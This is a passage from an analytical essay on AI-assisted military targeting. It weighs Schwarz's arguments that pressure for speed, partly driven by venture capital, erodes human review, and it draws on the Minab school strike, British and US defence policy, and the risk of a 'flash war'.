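The number of strikes alone is therefore weak evidence of how carefully anyone reviewed them. Staff may have vetted many of the opening day's targets before the war. If they had finished 800 of the 1,000 in advance, fifty reviewers would have had an average of six hours for each of the remaining 200. Some targets would still be reviewed faster than others, since a missile launcher about to move gets less time than a barracks. And a commander who has to approve every strike personally still has an average of 86 seconds for each, however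 many reviewers there are.

In a 2025 article on the British defence review, republished by Queen Mary University of London, Schwarz wrote that a small team of soldiers using Maven could reach "1,000 tactical decisions an hour", and credited CSET for the figure. Probasco (2024) writes in *Building the Tech Coalition*, the CSET report on how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven, that Army leaders hoped firing units could make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" in an hour, including decisions to dismiss targets as well as choose them. The corps had so far demonstrated that a targeting cell of roughly 20 people could match the performance of one that had relied on more than 2,000 staff in the 2003 Iraq war.

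Schwarz's "could" is accurate, but a reader might easily mistake the number for a measured capability. It is better evidence of what army leaders want than of what soldiers do. As a goal, it supports her concern. Even if all 20 people in such a cell did nothing but decide, each decision would get 72 seconds, which seems too short to check an unfamiliar building against independent sources. Schwarz also uses Bloomberg's figure of 80 targets an hour with Maven. Bloomberg reports that an operator without Maven could sign off on 30 an hour, or one every two minutes, so this step was already quick before AI.

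### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, a strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the Iranian city of Minab. More than 170 people died, most of them pupils. Klare cites a New York Times report that an ongoing US investigation had found the United States responsible. Critics blamed overreliance on AI for this and other damage to civilian sites.

The published explanations point mainly to old data. Global Security Review's *Why the first AI war is still a human struggle* argues that the targeting system probably relied on outdated intelligence about a school near a Revolutionary Guard compound, and that AI itself was probably not the cause. It adds that human operators validated the strike with satellite imagery. EGIC's *A remodelled war at scale* also blames outdated intelligence, along with poorly maintained no-strike lists, which record places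 that forces must not attack. Both are commentaries, not the findings of an inquiry, so their explanations are provisional.

If they are right, Minab was not a case of an officer having only seconds to decide. A school is a fixed site, so planners could have checked it weeks before the war. People also reviewed the strike and approved it. They may have deferred to the record in front of them, but nothing published so far shows that anyone had contrary evidence and ignored it. A reviewer with an extra hour would have caught the mistake only by consulting a source newer than the database.

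Speed may still have contributed at an earlier stage. EGIC cites former US defence officials who said their institutions put operational speed and lethality ahead of protecting civilians. Keeping a no-strike list up to date takes staff and produces no targets, so such an institution tends to neglect it. This would support Schwarz's view of military priorities more than her view of how individuals behave under pressure.

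### Separating speed, deference and bad data

An error is due to speed if the same people would have caught it with more time. It is due to deference if they had evidence against the software's output, or could easily have found some, and accepted the output anyway. It is due to bad data if the record was already wrong when they received it. By these tests, the twenty-second checks in Gaza, if they happened as the officers said, were a failure due to speed that commanders chose to accept. Minab looks like a failure due to bad data. The clearest evidence of individual deference comes from the aircraft experiments, which found it in a minority of trials and did not establish that haste increases it. Schwarz's claim that less time means less checking is therefore well supported, but her claim that less time also makes people more trusting remains unproven.

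The causes often overlap. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) points out that a single integrated screen can hide the source and quality of its data. An officer who cannot tell that a record is ten years old has no particular reason to ask for more time.

War on the Rocks (2026) recommends calibration and scepticism against automation bias, but neither helps with what it calls the triage trap, in which software presents one best target and filters out the alternatives before a commander sees them. For the trap, it proposes that military doctrine require systems to show competing explanations, other targets or their uncertainty, even when this slows the decision.

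## Is speed a military necessity?

Decision advantage is now official policy in Britain and the United States. Both governments say their enemies force them to move fast. Schwarz thinks much of the pressure comes from investors, suppliers and the armed forces themselves.

### The case for speed

In *Chief of Defence Staff Speech at London Tech Week*, Air Chief Marshal Sir Richard Knighton (2026), who heads the British armed forces, called war "quite literally a fight to the death" and said that the side that adopts technology faster will win. He drew on the OODA loop, the American fighter pilot John Boyd's cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. A commander who completes the cycle faster than the enemy acts before the enemy understands the situation. Knighton said that AI models could bring the cycle to "machine speed".

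Knighton's example was Ukraine, which moved and hid its air defences in the days before Russia invaded in 2022. This was one reason Russia failed to win control of the air. He argued that with the software the United States later used against Iran, Russia might have found the air defences in time and changed the course of the war.

In the UK Ministry of Defence's *The Strategic Defence Review 2025*, Defence Secretary John Healey likewise wrote that victory would go to whoever equipped their forces with new technology the fastest. The government accepted all 62 of the review's recommendations, including a "digital targeting web" that would connect sensors to weapons by 2027, at a cost of more than £1 billion. A satellite might spot a threat, for example, and a fighter jet, drone or team of hackers might then disable it. The ministry's *UK to deliver pioneering battlefield system and bolster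 cyber warfare capabilities* credits Ukraine's ability to find and attack many targets quickly with stopping the Russian advance early in the war.

Officials also argue that rivals will not wait. According to the British review, the country's competitors can be expected to ignore common ethical standards. In the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy (Department of War, 2026), Secretary Pete Hegseth described military AI as a race in which "speed wins". He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is how well an AI system does what people intend. The unclassified text gives no estimate of either risk.

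Missile defence has to be fast because incoming missiles leave little time to respond. A missile flying at five times the speed of sound covers about 1.7 kilometres a second near sea level. If a ship detects it 30 kilometres away, the crew has about 18 seconds before it hits. Supporters of military AI also argue that quick victories save lives. Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons company Anduril, has promised "the ability to swiftly win any war we are forced to enter".

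These arguments conflate the speed at which an army adopts new equipment with the speed at which it decides to attack, as Schwarz sometimes does too. The case for faster adoption is strong. According to Chatham House's *I was part of the team behind the UK Strategic Defence Review* (2025), British defence projects worth more than £20 million take an average of 6.5 years to procure, and few people would argue that this delay helps moral reflection. But an army could buy its drones in three months and still spend a day checking each building it plans to bomb. Most of the official evidence from Ukraine is about innovation and adaptation, so it gives less support for shortening those checks.

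### Speed as a value in itself

In her Carnegie Council interview, Schwarz said that speed, scale and innovation had become key values in defence, "sometimes to the detriment of other values". If speed were only a means, armed forces would give it up wherever it did not help them.

Hegseth's memo partly supports Schwarz. He ordered officials to rank AI projects by "speed and impact" and to report on how quickly the leading ones were being deployed. He wants soldiers to have the newest commercial models within 30 days of public release. He also lists testing and certification among the "blockers" to eliminate, and gives a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly, the power to waive any requirement not set by statute. Future funding for a system will depend mainly on how much people use it and how it affects missions. The memo does not include any measure of mistaken strikes or harm to civilians.

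Here faster adoption does affect decisions about targets. Testing finds faults before a system reaches the field. If the Pentagon cuts it short, the officers who use the software have to find more of the faults themselves, and they may have only minutes to do it. Still, Hegseth asks for impact as well as speed, and would presumably reject a fast system that lost battles. The memo is better evidence that the Pentagon treats slowness as a fault in itself than that it wants speed for no reason.

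Knighton's position is more guarded. He said Britain would not compromise on the responsible use of AI, and that people would remain accountable for decisions to use lethal force. But he also set up a task force to automate planning in military headquarters, where he wants to move from people helped by technology to "technology enabled by people". He said Britain should be prepared to run greater risks when the opportunity is greater.

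### What venture capital adds

Schwarz (2025), in *From blitzkrieg to blitzscaling*, argues that the way venture capital funds make money pushes armed forces towards speed. These funds raise money from pension funds, insurers and wealthy individuals, and buy stakes in young companies that they hope to sell at a large profit within about ten years.

Most companies in a venture capital fund fail or disappoint, and about 6 per cent of deals produce 60 per cent of the returns. Suppose a fund puts $10 million into each of 20 companies and wants to triple its $200 million. If 19 of them return a total of only $100 million, the last must return $500 million, or 50 times the fund's stake in it. Since the fund can't know which company that will be, it presses all of them to grow very fast. The investor Reid Hoffman calls putting speed ahead of efficiency, even when the outcome is uncertain, "blitzscaling".

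The defence market suited this model badly. Start-ups need to show growth every 12 to 18 months to raise more money, but the Pentagon typically took 18 to 24 months to finalise a contract. The large arms manufacturers also paid far less for start-ups than buyers of software companies did, so a defence start-up had to grow big enough to sell its shares to the public, which it could do only if the Pentagon bought more and bought faster.

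In Schwarz's account, investors and their companies set out to change their customer, the US military. They hired more than 50 former Pentagon officials and lobbied for quicker procurement. Palantir sued the US Army in 2016 over a contract competition that it said had shut it out. It won the suit and later secured the contract, worth $823 million. Investors also told stories of urgency, crisis and a coming war with China. Schwarz points out that such a crisis only has to be plausible, because investors can sell their shares at a profit before anyone learns whether it will happen.

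American venture investment in defence start-ups rose from $16 billion in 2019 to $33 billion in 2022. In Europe, such investment grew by around 130 per cent in 2025, according to Phenomenal World (2026). The British review recommended an advisory group that would include venture capital investors. The member of the review team who wrote for Chatham House said that the next two years would be critical "to demonstrate to investors that there is a market". This is close to what Schwarz describes, though the review team member considers it good policy.

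Schwarz's account better explains the pressure for faster buying than the pressure for faster killing. Schwarz (2025), in *When War Becomes a Tech Product*, writes that investors need the US government to work "at machine speed, not human speed", but a quicker contract doesn't by itself reduce the time an officer has to examine a target. Buying and killing are more closely linked in Brave1, a Ukrainian scheme that Schwarz (2026), in *Tech, Venture Capital and the Hype of War*, describes as an "Amazon for war". Soldiers obtain weapons with points they earn in combat: 40 for destroying a tank and about a dozen for killing a Russian soldier. Like the American body counts in Vietnam, this rewards killing directly. But Ukraine was fighting off an invasion and had its own urgent reasons to arm its best units quickly.

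Boyd had made the military's wish for tempo into a theory decades before Anduril existed, so the wish did not originate with investors. A company that profits from fear of China may also be right in its warnings about China. Schwarz accepts much of this. She writes that some of the industry's promises may come true and that some autonomy may bring an advantage in combat. But she argues that nobody can yet verify the promises, so defence ministries should take their time over them.

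### The British review and public debate

In her June 2025 article on the British review, which Queen Mary University of London republished, Schwarz argued that the targeting web could make the armed forces more lethal while weakening their ethical and legal integrity. The laws of war require attackers to do everything feasible to check that a target is military. The web would propose targets faster than people can, and would often leave soldiers minutes or even seconds to judge them. Schwarz quoted legal scholars who wrote that putting speed first "leaves little room for human judgement", and added "or restraint" herself.

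An official told Janes, a defence publisher, that the web drew on lessons from Gaza as well as Ukraine. Schwarz sees Gaza as one of the strongest reasons not to build such systems.

She also objected to the aim of making British forces "ten times more lethal", which the review sets only for the Army. In her 2026 essay, she traced "10x" to the vocabulary of technology investors and called its use for lethality "both meaningless and disturbing". RUSI's *The Strategic Defence Review and the Challenge of Turning Ambition into Action* also questions what a tenfold increase would mean, given that the head of the Army already planned to double its combat power by 2027 and again by 2030, a fourfold increase overall.

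Schwarz also told Computer Weekly that the sense of urgency "disallows a frank and nuanced and detailed debate", and that the countries most likely to be attacked with these weapons should have a large say. The British review is a partial counterexample, since it took eleven months, received more than 8,000 responses and consulted a panel of citizens. However, it covered the whole of defence, so it was a poor substitute for a public debate about how long a soldier should have to judge a target. Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board fits her description better, because its purpose is to get past internal objections quickly.

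### Swift victory, strategy and peace

Schwarz told the Carnegie Council that neither Gaza nor Ukraine is good evidence that AI weapons win wars quickly. Both wars dragged on and grew crueller. She accepts that drones and other new technology helped Ukraine hold off a stronger enemy, but adds that Ukraine relied on them mostly because it lacked other weapons.

This is a good reply to Luckey's promise but a weaker one to Knighton, who can say that Ukraine survived because it adapted quickly, and that a slower Ukraine might have lost within weeks. Two armies that both speed up may also fight each other to a standstill, where neither wins quickly but neither can safely slow down. The long wars undermine the claim that speed saves lives by shortening wars, but leave open whether an army needs speed to avoid defeat.

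Schwarz also argues that tactical action tends to displace strategy, by which she means thinking about how a war should end. She says that finding peace takes politics, which technology can't replace. A fast targeting system need not cause this problem, since the officers who approve strikes are not the ministers who negotiate, but it could if ministers start to judge a war by the number of targets struck. US forces struck thousands of targets in Iran, but that number is little guide to whether the United States got the outcome it wanted. The Pentagon also plans to use AI agents "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", so the pressure for speed may spread to the officers responsible for thinking about a campaign's purpose.

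Some military writers have doubts about speed. Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian general who wrote *On War* (1832), held that unused time favours the defender, so a side under attack may gain by waiting. Boyd's work only partly supports the case for going faster. As Knighton explained, the victors Boyd studied also relied on deception and on using their strength against an enemy's weakness. Boyd thought chaos followed when the world changed faster than an observer could adapt. Officers whose own software updates the picture faster than they can absorb it may therefore suffer the confusion they hoped to inflict on the enemy.

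### "Responsible AI" as legal compliance

Governments usually answer such worries with programmes for "responsible AI". In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, published in September 2026, Schwarz argues that these programmes' focus on legal compliance risks "hollowing out" ethics. She traces the word *responsibility* to the Latin for pledging something in return. She wants governments to ask whether what they are doing now is "likely to propel us into a more violent future", which legal reviews of weapons do not require them to do.

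The Pentagon's strategy goes further than the programmes Schwarz criticises. In a section on clarifying responsible AI, Hegseth rejected "utopian idealism" and ordered officials to write "any lawful use" into contracts for AI services. Suppliers could then no longer set limits stricter than the law, as Anthropic had tried to do. For Schwarz, who stresses that lawful acts can still be wrong, this removes one point at which someone might refuse to take part in such acts.

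But complying with the law can also slow a force down. Verifying targets, as the law requires, takes time, and a legal adviser who insisted on it would hold up many strikes. Schwarz herself relies on the duty to verify in her article on the British review. Legal checks fall short of ethics as she understands it, but they may protect more civilians than an appeal to officers' sense of responsibility, particularly when commanders are pressing for targets.

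### Missiles, rivals and the risk of a flash war

Schwarz does not fully answer the missile-defence example. Her 2021 paper uses ships' automatic guns to show how little control a person has at such speeds, but a captain with 18 seconds still has to decide whether to switch the gun on. A better reply is that the example is narrow. A gun that shoots down a missile in its last seconds of flight usually kills nobody, while other kinds of air defence can kill many people, as the crew of the USS Vincennes did when they mistook an airliner for an attacker. The example also does not justify rushing decisions about a list of buildings to strike.

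In her article on the British review, Schwarz responded to the objection that rivals will ignore ethics. She wrote that "this might be so", but that ethics is "also about who we are". That is a reason to accept some military disadvantage, but it doesn't settle how much a government should accept, which matters to a country that fears losing territory.

How much a force loses by slowing down depends on the target. A missile launcher may drive away within the hour, whereas a barracks will usually still be there tomorrow. If a force held every fixed target for a 24-hour check, each strike would come a day later, but with enough staff it could still carry out as many per day. Checking 1,000 targets a day for an hour each would take 125 people working eight-hour shifts. A state could do this without waiting for its rivals to agree, and fixed sites include schools like the one in Minab. A force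 would lose much more by slowing down over moving targets. Knighton's example of the hidden air defences is persuasive because it involves targets of this kind.

A smaller ally may have less freedom to choose its own pace. Schwarz told Computer Weekly that countries linking their systems to America's would probably have to conform to American practice. If answers on the shared network are due within a minute, a British officer who takes an hour may have no part in the decision.

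Schwarz's best argument against the race, which even a government with no interest in ethics could accept, is that it could lead to what scholars call a "flash war", a conflict that starts or escalates at machine speed, perhaps because of a faulty sensor. In an example from her article, an AI system warns commanders that a hostile tank is approaching the border. They have only minutes to check, so they attack, and the tank turns out to be a school bus. The other side then retaliates. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, compared this danger to the algorithmic stock market crash of 2010. Stock exchanges can halt trading when prices fall too fast, but no outside authority can stop both sides in a war.

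This risk affects whether a state gains by speeding up. If each state gains by speeding up regardless of what the other does, both will speed up, even if both would be safer slow, and only a limit that they can enforce would help. But if accidents are likely and serious enough, each state would rather stay slow as long as it trusts the other to do the same. The main obstacle to mutual limits would then be trust. Schwarz favours international rules and wrote in 2025 that Britain could still shape them. She too argued from urgency, warning that the window was "closing rapidly".

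Such limits would be hard to verify. Inspectors can count missile launchers but can't see how many minutes an officer spent on a target, and a force could remove a delay from its software overnight. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement was not binding and did not cover conventional targeting. Even a binding promise of human involvement in every strike would do little to slow targeting, because an officer who approves a strike after twenty seconds is still involved in the decision.
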